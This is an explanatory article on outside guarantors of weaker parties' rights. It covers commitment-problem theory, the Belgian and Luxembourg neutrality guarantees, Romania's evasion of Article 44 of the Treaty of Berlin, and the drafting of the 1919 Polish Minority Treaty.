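# Minority protection treaties and outside guarantors of weaker parties' rights

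## What an outside guarantee is and why weak parties seek one

An outside guarantee is a promise by one party, the guarantor, to make a second party keep its obligations to a third, weaker one. The second party is called the bound party, and the third, whose rights or safety the guarantee covers, is the protected party. In 1919, for example, Poland promised equal treatment to the Germans, Jews, Ukrainians and other minorities inside its new borders, and the League of Nations, an international organisation that began work the following year, undertook to see that Poland kept its word. Poland was the bound party, the minorities were the protected parties and the League was the guarantor. More than a dozen states accepted similar duties between 1919 and 1932, in treaties, chapters of treaties and declarations known together as the minority treaties. Great powers had made comparable promises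 to small neutral states in the nineteenth century, and states and international organisations have continued to make them since 1945.

### The commitment problem

A government may need the cooperation of a minority that has armed men or holds a province, and may offer it schools, courts and equal citizenship in return for loyalty. Once the minority has handed in its weapons and let in government officials, it has much less to withhold, and the government can gain by taking back what it gave. Both sides can foresee this, so the minority has reason to refuse even an offer made in good faith. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the party making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it.

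James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the idea its standard form with a story of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other from behind, at no risk, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may still fail to make peace, because neither can convince the other that he will hold his fire. In ordinary dealings, people learn to cooperate because others will refuse to deal with them later if they cheat. That doesn't work here, since the victim of the first betrayal may not be alive to retaliate. A minority that fears expulsion or massacre is in much the same position.

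Fearon also modeled what happens when one side is growing stronger. State A's chance of winning a war against state B rises from w₁ now to w₂ from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand everything that B would rather concede than fight over, and no promise A makes today removes that temptation. Until then, the most A can offer B is the whole of the disputed good for one period. B still does better to attack at once whenever δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is the harm B suffers from fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of strength and fighting would do it little harm. Neither state in the model misjudges the other's strength or motives. Because war wastes resources, some division of the good would leave both better off if a third party could enforce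 it.

The same logic applies to concessions that shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union. Fearon says one main reason was that the Finns could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are also fundamentally commitment problems.

In *Containing Fear*, Lake and Rothchild (1996) extended Fearon's argument about states to ethnic groups within one state. They argue that stable relations between groups rest on a written or tacit contract with safeguards such as shared cabinets, vetoes, minority control of key parts of the economy, and a balance of nationalities in the army and police. In their view, the minority decides whether the contract survives because it has the most to fear from a breach. The safeguards weaken when the balance of power shifts, which can happen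 suddenly when borders change. When Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up, a group's strength came to depend on its numbers within a single republic rather than across the whole federation. Similarly, in 1918 the Germans of Bohemia went from being a leading nationality of the Austrian empire to being a minority in Czechoslovakia.

Lake and Rothchild, drawing on the political scientist Barry Weingast, argue that a group may choose to fight if it sees even a slight chance of genocide, whatever the other side intends. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found the same obstacle in peace talks between governments and rebels. A settlement can postpone disarmament or spread it over many small steps, but at some point each side gives up the means to defend itself, and the other can wait until then to attack. Even a plan that is 95 percent safe can be unacceptable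 to a group that would be exposed to attack if it failed.

Some minorities may not need an outside guarantor. Lake and Rothchild point to Belgium, a polarised country that conducts its politics peacefully because its state is strong enough to contain these fears. But domestic majorities control domestic safeguards, and a parliament can usually repeal the protections it grants. The case for a guarantor is strongest where the state is new or where the majority itself is the danger. Many of the minorities of 1919 had never been strong enough to fight for terms, so an outside guarantee had to substitute for the bargaining power they lacked.

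### An illustration in numbers

In Walter's account, a guarantor makes cheating less rewarding than keeping the agreement. As an invented example, suppose a state can gain 10 by seizing a minority's property. The minority's own resistance, through strikes, lawsuits and unrest, reduces that gain to 8. A guarantor would impose a loss of 20, but only with probability p, since it might not notice the seizure or might not care to act. The state's expected gain is then 8 − 20p, so the threat deters the seizure only if p is at least 0.4.

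The guarantor does not have to be certain to act, because a heavy penalty can make up for some doubt. If the penalty is 10, p has to reach 0.8, and a penalty below 8 does not deter the state even when it is certain. The required p also depends on the minority's own strength. If its resistance had imposed a loss of 10 on the state, it would have needed no guarantor. If its resistance collapses, the required p rises from 0.4 to 0.5 for a penalty of 20. A guarantee that leads the protected party to lower its own defences therefore has to be stronger than one that does not.

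So far p has been taken as given, but it depends on a decision that the guarantor has yet to make. Suppose the guarantor would lose 5, in trade or soldiers' lives, by punishing the state, and that the minority's fate is worth 3 to it. Acting would leave it 2 worse off, so it will not act. If the state knows this, p is zero and the seizure goes ahead as if there were no guarantee. The guarantor then has the same commitment problem as the state, because it too has made a promise that it will later prefer to break. Walter therefore includes a self-interest in upholding the promise among the conditions for a credible guarantee.

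For Lake and Rothchild, the outside power's present behaviour matters less than whether the parties expect it to be there "tomorrow, and in the days and years after that." They also argue that a half-hearted guarantee can be worse than none. The weaker party hears the public promise and holds out for better terms than its strength would justify, while the stronger party notices the hesitation and presses on. In the illustration, this happens when the minority believes p is 0.6 and the government believes it is 0.1.

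A guarantor can also offer monitoring without promising punishment. In *Window for Peace*, a study of guarantees in civil wars, Dwyer (2017) distinguishes transparency guarantees, under which outsiders monitor and verify what the parties do, from enforcement guarantees, under which outsiders may use force to protect one party from another. Monitoring makes a breach more likely to be discovered, but it raises p only if somebody is prepared to act on the information.

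### Collective guarantees, several guarantees and assurances

When more than one state guarantees a promise, the wording determines what each state owes. Under a several guarantee, each guarantor must or may enforce the promise alone. A collective guarantee, on one reading, obliges the guarantors only when all of them act together. A security assurance is a promise to respect a state's security, with no duty to defend it.

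The narrow reading of "collective" comes from a speech that Lord Derby, the British prime minister, gave in the House of Lords on 4 July 1867, after Britain had joined in guaranteeing Luxembourg's neutrality. According to Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates, Derby held that a several guarantee binds each party individually to do its utmost, while under a collective guarantee no single party can be called on to take up arms if the guarantors disagree. His best evidence was a pair of treaties from 1856. In March of that year, seven powers, including the Ottoman Empire, guaranteed "in common" their promise to respect Ottoman independence and territory. Fifteen days later, Britain, Austria and France signed another treaty guaranteeing the same thing "jointly and severally" and agreed to treat any breach as a cause for war. Derby argued that this second treaty would have been pointless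 if the first had already bound each power individually.

Not everyone accepted this. The Spectator of 15 June 1867 printed part of a letter by the jurist Montague Bernard, who compared the guarantors to people standing surety for a debt. Each could insist that the others be called on at the same time and share the burden. On that view, "collective" is a rule for sharing the work, and one guarantor's default does not release the rest. Drafters can avoid the argument by using both "collectively" and "severally". The parties to the Locarno pact of 1925, which covered Germany's western borders, "collectively and severally guarantee" its terms, in the text reprinted in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*.

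The invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose two guarantors share the cost of 5 equally. Each contributes 2.5 to protect something it values at 3, so joint action is worthwhile, but either would lose 2 by acting alone. Each will therefore act only if it is sure the other will, and one refusal returns p to zero. Under a collective guarantee as Derby understood it, the other guarantor can then also stay out without breaking its promise. With three guarantors, any two can gain by acting together, so each would prefer to leave the work to the other two. Lake and Rothchild think this a plausible reading of American hesitation over Bosnia in the early 1990s, when two presidents held back in the hope that the Europeans would carry the burden.

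The difference between a guarantee and an assurance depends partly on national usage. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate Ukraine's 1994 assurances, said at the event published as Brookings' *The Budapest Memorandum at 20* (2014) that to an American a guarantee means a commitment of military force and an assurance means something less. He added that even NATO's founding treaty leaves each ally to respond to an attack as it sees fit. International law distinguishes the two terms less sharply. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, observes that either word can describe anything from a political undertaking to a duty of military support, and recalls that President Nixon gave South Vietnam "absolute assurances" of severe retaliation on its behalf. The choice of word is a clue to what a guarantor intends, but a weak party takes a risk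 if it relies on that alone.

### Who acts as guarantor

Three arrangements recur in the history of such promises, and each has its own way of going wrong.

A disinterested outsider has no claim on the bound party's territory and no favourite in the quarrel, so both sides can accept it as fair. But it also has little reason to enforce the settlement if doing so would take more from it than the settlement is worth to it. Lake and Rothchild cite the United States in Somalia, which was unwilling to accept any substantial loss of life to secure the peace. They also describe a seemingly uncommon kind of outsider that cares about a stable outcome but not much about who wins, and cite Britain's role in the Zimbabwe settlement as a case where this worked.

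A kin state, whose majority shares the nationality, language or religion of the minority, has the opposite qualities. Germany had this relation to the Germans of interwar Poland, and Turkey has it to the Turkish Cypriots. A kin state may well have more at stake than it would lose by acting, and its threat to act is easy to believe. The bound party, however, may suspect that the kin state wants the territory as well as the minority's welfare, and will act whatever happens. That suspicion undermines the deterrent, because a threat restrains a government only if compliance removes it. Suppose the kin state would impose the loss of 20 with probability 0.6 after a seizure, but with probability 0.3 even if the government behaved perfectly. Good behaviour then reduces the government's expected loss from 12 to 6, and this saving of 6 is less than the 8 it can make by seizing the property. The minority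 may suffer too, if the government comes to see it as preparing the way for a hostile neighbour.

In the remaining arrangement, the likely attackers are themselves the guarantors. This makes sense because a promise of restraint is worth most when it comes from states with armies nearby. Earl Russell, a former prime minister, argued in the 1867 debate that if France and Prussia both respected Luxembourg's neutrality, there was very little danger that anyone would have to intervene. Lord Houghton, whose question had opened the debate, had already objected that the only states likely to violate the treaty had all signed it. If a breach by one of them released the others, the guarantee would disappear when it was needed. Hansard records that a critic in the Commons had complained some three weeks earlier that, under such a guarantee, no signatory would have to defend Luxembourg unless the attacker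 was some small outside power or, perhaps, the emperor of China. The danger later became real for Ukraine, because Russia was among the states that had given it assurances in 1994.

Actual guarantees often mix these types. The League was designed as a disinterested outsider, but from 1926 Germany, the kin state of large minorities in Poland and Czechoslovakia, had a permanent seat on the League Council, which supervised the minority treaties.

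### The organs of the League

That body was the Council, a small executive in which a few great powers (at first Britain, France, Italy and Japan) sat permanently beside a changing group of elected members. The Assembly, where every member state had one vote, normally met once a year and could debate any matter within the League's concern. The Secretariat, the permanent staff in Geneva, prepared both bodies' business and handled their correspondence. Except on procedural questions and in certain other cases, the Council and the Assembly could decide only if every member present agreed. A state without a Council seat sat as a voting member when the Council considered a matter that specially affected it, so an accused government could often help to block a decision against itself. Japan, a permanent member, used its single vote in 1931 to defeat a resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops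 in Manchuria. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which opened at The Hague in 1922, was separate from these political bodies. It gave binding judgments in disputes between states that had accepted its jurisdiction, and advisory opinions on legal questions that the Council or the Assembly put to it. Private persons and minority groups could not bring cases there.

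## Great-power guarantees before 1919: Belgium, Luxembourg and the Jews of Romania

Before the League existed, the great powers were the usual guarantors in Europe. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia met in conference when a crisis arose and wrote terms into a treaty. They left no council, staff or court to oversee the result, so each government had to decide, perhaps decades later, what the treaty still obliged it to do. Belgium received a promise of this kind in 1839, Luxembourg in 1867, and the Jews of Romania, as a minority rather than a state, in 1878.

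### Belgium, 1831 to 1870

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and in 1831 the five powers drew up terms of separation and undertook to uphold them. Belgium did not receive all the territory it was due, and in 1832 it asked the powers to enforce its rights. Prussia, Russia and Austria declined to use force, while Britain and France sent ships and troops. In the 1867 debate on Luxembourg, reported in Hansard, Lord Derby cited the episode as an example of a several guarantee. Three of the five guarantors had nevertheless stayed out, and Belgium got help because the other two were willing to give it.

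The final settlement came on 19 April 1839 in three linked treaties, one between Belgium and the Netherlands and one between the five powers and each of those two countries. Article VII of the terms made Belgium "an independent and perpetually neutral State" and required it to stay neutral towards all other states. Article I of the powers' treaty with Belgium placed these terms "under the guarantee of their said Majesties", in the translation printed in Hansard for 5 August 1914.

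That phrase was the treaty's only enforcement provision. It did not specify whether the guarantors had to act together, what would count as a breach or how much help each owed. Derby thought the guarantee was several, binding each guarantor separately, whereas *A Popular History of The Great War* calls it collective. In return for the guarantee, Belgium had to remain permanently neutral. It could not seek allies, so it depended on its guarantors more than other small states did.

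When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, each promised to respect Belgian neutrality as long as the other did. William Gladstone, the British prime minister, told the Commons that a violation by either side would release the other from its promise, so the first breach could open Belgium to both armies (Hansard, 8 August 1870). His government had offered both countries identical treaties on 30 July to address this problem.

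Britain signed treaties to protect Belgian neutrality with Prussia on 9 August 1870 and with France two days later. The *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French* (London Gazette, 1870) committed Britain to use its navy and army alongside France if Prussia and its allies violated that neutrality. The Prussian treaty, also printed in the London Gazette, contained the matching commitment against France. Britain would defend Belgium but take no part in the "general operations" of the war. The arrangement was to last until twelve months after the peace, when Belgium's security would again depend on the treaty of 1839.

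Benjamin Disraeli, the leader of the opposition, welcomed the aim but had two doubts about the method. He questioned whether it was wise to add a second treaty when the existing guarantee was already explicit. He also couldn't see how Britain could join one belligerent against the other and then stop at the Belgian frontier. Gladstone replied to the first doubt that the 1839 treaty hardly covered a case in which each belligerent had made its restraint conditional on the other's. The second doubt was never tested, because neither army invaded Belgium.

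It is hard to know how much credit the new treaties deserve, since both sides had already declared that they would stay out of Belgium. But the treaties repaired several defects of the old guarantee. Each belligerent now knew beforehand that invading Belgium would bring Britain in against it, and Britain's promise did not depend on Austria or Russia. Gladstone's looser view of the permanent obligation gave a state relying on the 1839 treaty alone reason to worry. On 10 August he told the Commons that he could not accept that a guarantee binds every party to it "irrespectively altogether of the particular position" in which that party finds itself.

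### Belgium in 1914

The British cabinet took a similar view when war threatened in 1914. On 29 July it concluded that the question of defending Belgian neutrality was "rather one of policy than of ...", according to the historian John W. Young in *The Asquith Cabinet and the Decision to send an Expeditionary Force*. The ministers were deeply divided. Lewis Harcourt, a leading opponent of intervention, believed that day that he could get at least nine colleagues in the cabinet of nineteen to resign with him.

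Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality, and reported their answers to the Commons on 3 August 1914 (Hansard). France said it would, unless another power violated that neutrality first. The German foreign minister doubted that his government could answer at all, because a reply might disclose part of its plan of campaign.

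On the evening of 2 August, Germany demanded passage for its troops and gave Belgium twelve hours to respond. It alleged that French forces were about to march through Belgium. The Belgian government refused, German troops crossed the frontier, and King Albert appealed to Britain for diplomatic intervention. Britain declared war on 4 August, and two days later the cabinet agreed to send an army to the continent.

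How far the treaty caused this decision is debatable. Grey told the Commons that the guarantee served the guarantors' interests as well as Belgium's, and Britain had long wanted to keep any strong power from controlling the coast facing it. Many of those who favoured war also wanted to support France, but friendship with France had not been enough to unite the cabinet. Young finds that H. H. Asquith, the prime minister, persuaded his colleagues to send the army by stressing the help it might bring to Belgium and playing down the military understanding with France. The treaty gave ministers who would not have fought for France a reason to fight, even though they had denied a week earlier that it obliged them to.

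Britain thus honoured the guarantee in the plain sense, but it did not protect Belgium from the invasion that the guarantee was supposed to prevent. Germany, one of Belgium's own guarantors, occupied nearly the whole country for four years, until the war ended in November 1918. Belgium recovered its independence with the Allied victory. A guarantor that arrives after the attack can punish the attacker and may eventually restore what the victim lost, but people must live under occupation until then.

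The guarantee had first failed as a deterrent. *A Popular History of The Great War* reports the argument that the Kaiser and his advisers would have paused if Grey had made it clear in July that Britain would treat a violation of Belgium as a cause for war. The contrast with 1870 gives this some support, because Gladstone's government had announced the penalty for a violation in advance. But the British cabinet in 1914 could hardly announce a decision it had not yet made. The German minister's worry about his plan of campaign also suggests that the plan already included the route through Belgium. A warning in the last week of July might have come too late to change it, even if Berlin had believed that Britain would fight.

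### Luxembourg and the collective guarantee

Luxembourg was a grand duchy under the king of the Netherlands, and its fortress, one of the strongest in Europe, had a Prussian garrison. France tried to acquire the duchy in 1867, which for a time threatened to cause a war with Prussia. Under the treaty of 11 May 1867, Prussia agreed to withdraw its garrison, the fortifications were to be demolished, and the duchy became permanently neutral under the "collective guarantee" of the powers. Luxembourg would then have little to rely on except that guarantee.

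Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary and Lord Derby's son, had at first proposed only that the powers should respect the duchy's neutrality. According to the minutes Derby read out in the Lords, Count Bernstorff, the Prussian ambassador, hoped Luxembourg would have the same guarantee as Belgium and proposed adding the words about a collective guarantee. Stanley agreed, but he told the Commons that he had done so with more doubt and anxiety than he had felt on any other public question.

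He then read the new words narrowly. In the explanation that The Spectator quoted, he did not want Britain to have to act "single-handed", but he allowed that the powers might be "called upon for their collective action". Derby went further, saying that if a signatory violated the duchy's neutrality, each of the others could decide for itself what to do.

Derby supported this with awkward hypothetical cases. Prussia might enter Luxembourg to forestall a French attack, and he doubted that Prussia meant to oblige everyone else to fight on France's side. France and Prussia might both march in, leaving Britain to begin what he called "a sort of triangular duel". Or Russia and Austria might hold back, leaving Britain to act alone without a large enough army. These cases show why a government might refuse an unlimited duty to fight single-handed.

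They do much less to answer Lord Houghton's objection that the likeliest invaders had signed the treaty. If "all the powers" includes the invader, a call for unanimous action can never succeed.

The Duke of Argyll raised a case that Derby's answer had not covered, in which one signatory broke the treaty and all the others jointly called on Britain for help. Argyll thought that Britain would then have a legal as well as a moral duty to act with them. This seems the better reading, because it spares each guarantor from having to fight alone, which was Stanley's stated concern, while leaving the promise some force against the states most likely to break it. Bernstorff's request for the same guarantee as Belgium's is also hard to reconcile with Derby's claim that Prussia had knowingly asked for something weaker. Earl Russell accepted Derby's technical reading but regretted its effect abroad.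 He told the Lords that people in Prussia were commonly saying it was no use signing a treaty with England, because England would find a means of escape.

German troops entered Luxembourg soon after dawn on 2 August 1914, and by 8.30 they held the railway station in the capital. According to the historian Gordon Martel, the grand duchess protested to the Kaiser. The German chancellor replied that the operation was meant to protect railways under German management, and promised compensation for any damage. Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, took a copy of the 1867 treaty to Grey. Grey answered that it was a collective instrument and that a German violation released Britain from any obligation. Cambon said that the word "honour" might have to be struck from the British vocabulary.

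Argyll's reading would not have saved the duchy either. Of the guarantors, Austria-Hungary was Germany's ally, and Italy and the Netherlands stayed neutral, so the remaining signatories could not have made a joint call. Guarantors who are required to act together are least likely to do so in a general war, when they are on opposite sides.

The collective wording of Luxembourg's guarantee only partly explains why Britain fought over Belgium and not over Luxembourg. The cabinet had hesitated to admit a legal duty even to Belgium. Martel reports that six ministers who met on the morning of 2 August were untroubled by the invasion of Luxembourg but thought they might reconsider their opposition to war if Germany invaded Belgium "wholesale". Belgium had a coast opposite England, and Disraeli had told the Commons in 1870 that it was of the highest importance to have free and unthreatening communities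 there. Luxembourg was small and inland, beyond the reach of British ships. Britain had much less reason to fight for it, and the collective wording offered a respectable way to stay out.

### Romania and Article 44

The promise to Romania's Jews, like the later minority treaties, concerned how a government treated people under its own rule. In 1878 the great powers met at the Congress of Berlin to settle the Balkans after Russia's victory over the Ottoman Empire. Romania, until then formally subject to the Ottoman sultan, wanted them to recognise its independence. William Waddington, the French foreign minister, argued that a state asking to join the European family must accept the burdens of membership along with the benefits, according to the minutes in Lucien Wolf's *Notes on the Diplomatic History of the Jewish Question* (1919). Disraeli, by then Lord Beaconsfield and British prime minister,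 said he could not suppose for an instant that the congress would recognise Romania on any other terms.

Article 44 of the Treaty of Berlin forbade Romania to use religion as a reason for excluding anyone from civil and political rights, public office or any trade or profession. It also promised freedom of worship to citizens and foreigners, and equal treatment to the nationals of all the powers whatever their faith. The powers made their recognition of Romania conditional on these terms, but they set up no body to monitor its conduct and gave the Jews no procedure for complaining.

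Romania's evasion of Article 44 began with who counted as a Romanian. The state classed its Jews as foreigners by descent, including those whose families had lived there for centuries. Scurtu's *The Political-Juridical statue of the Jews* quotes Article 7 of the 1866 constitution, which let foreigners become citizens only if they were "of the Christian rite". A rule against religious discrimination did not by itself make Jews citizens, so Romania could concede the whole principle of Article 44 and still deny them the vote as aliens.

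The delegates at Berlin knew about this gap. On 10 July 1878, three days before the signing, Count Launay of Italy proposed a sentence under which Romania's Jews would acquire Romanian nationality as of right, unless they already had a foreign one. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who was presiding, objected to reopening settled matters. The drafting committee kept its text, and Launay got only a record of his proposal in the minutes. Wolf writes that the congress thought its intentions clear enough and relied on Romania's good faith. The signed text left Romania to decide on citizenship, on which the Jews' other rights depended, whereas Launay's sentence would have taken effect without any further decision in Bucharest.

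Romania amended its constitution in October 1879. The new Article 7 first repeated the treaty's principle that religious belief would be no obstacle to acquiring or exercising civil and political rights. It then set out how foreigners could be naturalized. An applicant had to petition the government, stating his capital, occupation and wish to settle in Romania. He then had to live there for ten years and show that he was useful to the country.

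The amendment waived the ten-year wait for some people, such as founders of large businesses, and for those born and raised in Romania to resident parents who had never had foreign protection. On its face, the waiver covered most native Jews, but another clause required a separate law for each naturalisation, so each of them still needed an individual act of parliament. The exception was men who had fought in the war of independence, whom a single law could naturalise as a group. Only Romanians and naturalised citizens could buy rural land.

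Romania naturalised very few Jews. *Documentary Testimonies regarding the Changing of Article 7 in the Constitution* gives a total of 85 between 1879 and 1900, or about four a year, out of about 370 who applied, though this probably leaves out the veterans naturalised as a group. Matikainen (2006), in *Great Britain, British Jews, and the international protection of Romanian Jews, 1900-1914*, puts the Jewish population at roughly 270,000 in the early twentieth century, which means there was about one successful application for every 3,200 Jews.

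Romania could naturalise people in large numbers when it wanted to. In 1878 it acquired Dobrogea, a Black Sea province with many Muslim inhabitants. Sâmbrian and Sâmbrian-Toma note that a law of March 1880 gave these Muslims citizenship. The Jews of the same province waited thirty years, according to a letter that the Conjoint Committee, a body representing British Jews, sent to Grey in 1913. The committee was an advocate for the Jews, but the comparison suggests that the obstacle was more than procedural.

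The treaty had almost identical articles for Serbia, Bulgaria and Montenegro, and by Wolf's account those states carried them out. They had the same guarantors as Romania and faced no stronger means of enforcement. Serbia, however, had only a few thousand Jews, so the promise of equality was much easier for the majority to keep there than in Romania.

### Recognition in 1880 and what followed

Romania sent the diplomat Vasile Boerescu round the European courts in the summer of 1879 to win acceptance for the new Article 7. Austria had no objection, and the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Berlin Congress* connects this with the position of Austria's own Jewish subjects. Article 44 promised them equal treatment in Romania, as it did the nationals of every power. Jews visiting from Austria therefore had a government to insist on their rights, while Jews born in Romania had none. Britain, France and Germany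 held out until 20 February 1880, when they recognised Romania in identical notes.

In the text that Wolf prints, the British government said it could not regard the amendment as "a complete fulfilment" of the powers' views, and it objected in particular to individual naturalisation for people who had no other nationality. It recognised Romania anyway, citing assurances of future progress and a wish to show friendship. Three days later John Simon, a Liberal member of parliament, asked in the Commons whether the reform would reach more than 1,500 or 2,000 people out of about 250,000. According to Hansard for 23 February 1880, the Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that Romania had changed its constitution "in conformity with" Article 44. He did not mention the reservation that his government had just delivered in Bucharest.

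Germany also had money at stake, because German investors had bought heavily into Romanian railways through a company founded by the promoter Bethel Strousberg. The company got into difficulties in the early 1870s. Bismarck wanted the Romanian state to buy out the shareholders on acceptable terms, and he withheld recognition while the two sides bargained. The Romanian parliament approved the purchase shortly before the notes of February 1880. Jewish equality had been useful to Bismarck as a further reason for delay. Once the shareholders had their settlement, he had little reason to keep pressing for equality, and Britain and France were not prepared to withhold recognition without him.

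Recognition had been the powers' best means of pressure. Romania wanted it badly enough to rewrite its constitution, and while the powers withheld it they could still have asked for a law that naturalised native Jews as a group. Once they had granted it, they couldn't easily threaten to withdraw it, because that would have meant breaking off relations with a working government and endangering their own trade and influence for people who were not their citizens. The rebels in Walter's study of civil wars risk betrayal once they have disarmed. The powers put themselves in a similar position by recognising Romania before it had carried out its side of the bargain.

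The treatment of the Jews then grew worse. John Hay, the American secretary of state, listed the restrictions in a dispatch of 17 July 1902. Jews could not own land or even work it as labourers, and they could not live in rural districts. Employers had to hire two Romanians for every "unprotected alien". A 1902 law also barred foreigners from the skilled trades unless their home countries gave Romanians the same right. As Wolf explains, a stateless Jewish artisan had no home country, so he could never meet the condition.

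Hay conceded that the United States had not signed the Treaty of Berlin and could not formally invoke it. He based his protest on humanity and on an American interest, because the persecution was driving destitute emigrants to the United States. In August he sent the argument to the European powers and asked them to persuade Romania to reconsider. Britain agreed to seek a joint protest by the signatories, but Russia and Germany refused to take part. Russia had been unlikely to join, because its delegate at Berlin had defended his government's special restrictions on Jews in Russia.

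The American note therefore failed in its main purpose. Romania's Jews remained without citizenship, and the powers took no collective action. The note may still have helped end the trades law, which Wolf reports Romania hurried to annul as soon as news of the proposed joint protest got out. Wolf had been active in the campaign and perhaps had reason to think well of its results, but his account is plausible because the Romanian government did not yet know that the powers would disagree.

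After this the Conjoint Committee looked for occasions when the powers would again have something to withhold. In 1908 Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia seemed likely to lead to a conference on the Treaty of Berlin, so the committee asked Grey to put Romania on the agenda. The conference never met, but Grey ordered an inquiry and then acknowledged in writing that Romania had not fulfilled its pledges.

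The next opportunity came in 1913, when the Balkan states redrew their borders at Bucharest. The United States suggested a clause protecting religious liberty in the transferred territories. Romania's prime minister, Titu Maiorescu, thought the clause unnecessary because he considered the principle already universally accepted. The committee pointed out to Grey that Romania had itself insisted at the same conference on written guarantees for the Koutzo-Vlachs, a minority in neighbouring states who were related to the Romanians.

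Grey agreed to consult the other powers about reaffirming the religious clauses before they recognised the new borders, and he repeated the assurance in the last week of July 1914, days before war broke out. Romania's Jews won the right to citizenship only in 1919, when Romania had to accept it under the peace treaties, according to Radio Romania International's *100 Years of Citizenship for Jewish Romanians* (2019). The treaties' drafters knew that Article 44 had failed.

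## The Polish Minority Treaty of 1919 and the states it was extended to

The peacemakers in Paris in 1919 redrew central and eastern Europe largely on the principle that each nation should govern itself, but its peoples lived too closely mixed for any frontier to separate them. *The League of Nations and the Protection of Minorities* puts the number left outside their kin states at sixteen to eighteen million. A 1922 estimate it cites includes about 7.6 million Germans, nearly 3 million Hungarians and, in Poland, 3.7 million Ruthenians, or Ukrainians. Jews, who had no kin state, are additional to that total. About 3.5 million of them lived in Poland, according to the Joint Foreign Committee's *Report of the Delegation of the Jews of the British Empire* (1920).

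The victorious powers had practical reasons to care about these minorities. COJS's *June 16, 1919 Pogroms*, a page from an online archive of Jewish history, emphasizes two of them over philanthropy: the powers had promised Germany in June 1919 to protect the Germans they were handing over to other states, and their own armies would have to uphold the new order.

Violence against Jews made the matter more urgent. When Polish forces took the city of Lwów from the Ukrainians in November 1918, soldiers and civilians attacked the Jewish quarter and killed dozens of people. In April 1919, while the conference was in session, Polish troops in Pińsk shot about 35 Jews whom their commander took for Bolsheviks.

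### The Jewish delegations in Paris

British Jewish leaders wrote a draft before the conference opened, with Romania's evasion of Article 44 in mind. Lucien Wolf, the historian of that article, was secretary of their delegation. The draft would have made everyone born in Poland a Polish citizen unless they claimed another nationality. It would also have let religious and cultural minorities run their own schools and charities, provided the schools taught Polish. The Joint Foreign Committee thought this second provision necessary because a dominant nation could turn equal rights into "an engine of majority tyranny". For example, a law requiring every child to attend a Polish-language school would treat everyone alike but still end Yiddish schooling.

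The Alliance Israélite, a French Jewish organisation, added a means of enforcement. Any person or community harmed by a breach would have the right to complain to the League's executive and seek its protection.

The Zionists and the delegations from eastern Europe wanted more, and at meetings on 5 and 6 April they insisted on asking the conference to recognise the Jews of their countries as a separate nationality with its own political institutions. The British and French delegations refused, the British partly because they had already learned that the conference would not agree. The two sides disagreed about whether rights should belong only to individual citizens, as civil rights did, or also to the Jewish community as a body, as national rights would have. Western Jews had won equality as British or French citizens and had reason to fear that talk of a Jewish nation would put it in doubt.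 In eastern Europe, where Poles, Ukrainians and Lithuanians all organised as nations, citizenship alone could look like an invitation to assimilate.

The two camps presented their cases separately. Louis Marshall, an American constitutional lawyer, kept them in touch, since he chaired the eastern Europeans' committee and also worked with Wolf on the drafting.

### The Committee on New States and the Polish objections

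In early May the leaders of the great powers set up a Committee on New States to write the treaties. COJS's *June 16, 1919 Refugees / Minority Rights* describes it as short of time and dominated by its British and American members. The French diplomat Philippe Berthelot chaired it. Article 93 of the draft peace with Germany already committed Poland to sign a treaty protecting its minorities, so the committee only had to settle the contents.

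Ignacy Paderewski, Poland's prime minister, sent a long memorandum of protest in mid-June. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919), Berthelot reported to the leaders of the great powers that Paderewski objected to any special treaty, so no change of wording could satisfy him. The committee still answered three specific complaints.

Paderewski thought that special clauses for Jews would place them outside the national community. The committee replied that most Polish Jews wanted precise guarantees and that their present situation justified these. Paderewski also objected that the treaty would protect Germans in Poland while nothing protected Poles in Germany. Berthelot wrote that more than 800,000 Germans were about to come under Polish rule, whereas very few Poles would remain in Germany apart from migrant miners in Westphalia.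 He admitted that the committee would have asked for a clause covering the Poles in Upper Silesia if it had known earlier that the region would vote on its future. Third, Paderewski complained that the treaty interfered with Poland's constitution.

The committee proposed five changes, and Poland got most of these concessions. They reduced the number of articles that Poland had to treat as fundamental law, restricted the Germans' schooling rights to certain districts, and made it clear that Jews could not use the Sabbath to avoid military service. They also made the treaty easier to amend. Poland still had to accept a special treaty under League guarantee, and Paderewski and his fellow delegate Roman Dmowski signed it on 28 June 1919, the day Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles.

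### Articles 1 to 11

The Office of the Historian's *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* (1919) gives the full text. Article 2 promised all inhabitants of Poland, including foreigners, freedom of worship and protection of life and liberty. Most of the other rights were limited to Polish nationals, so the drafters had to define who qualified.

Under Article 3, German, Austrian, Hungarian and Russian nationals habitually resident in Polish territory became Polish nationals "without the requirement of any formality". Adults could choose another nationality open to them. Those who did had to move to that country within a year but could keep their land and houses in Poland. Article 4 gave Polish nationality to people born in the territory to parents habitually resident there, even if they had since moved away. Article 6 gave it to everyone born in Poland in future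 who was not born a national of another state. None of these people needed an official to approve an application or a parliament to pass a law for their family. Count Launay had proposed much the same for Romania's Jews in 1878, but the Congress of Berlin left it out of its treaty.

Article 7 made all Polish nationals equal before the law, with the same civil and political rights whatever their race, language or religion. They could use any language in private, in business, in worship, in the press and at public meetings. Poland could have an official language, but it had to give people who spoke another language "adequate facilities" to use that language in court.

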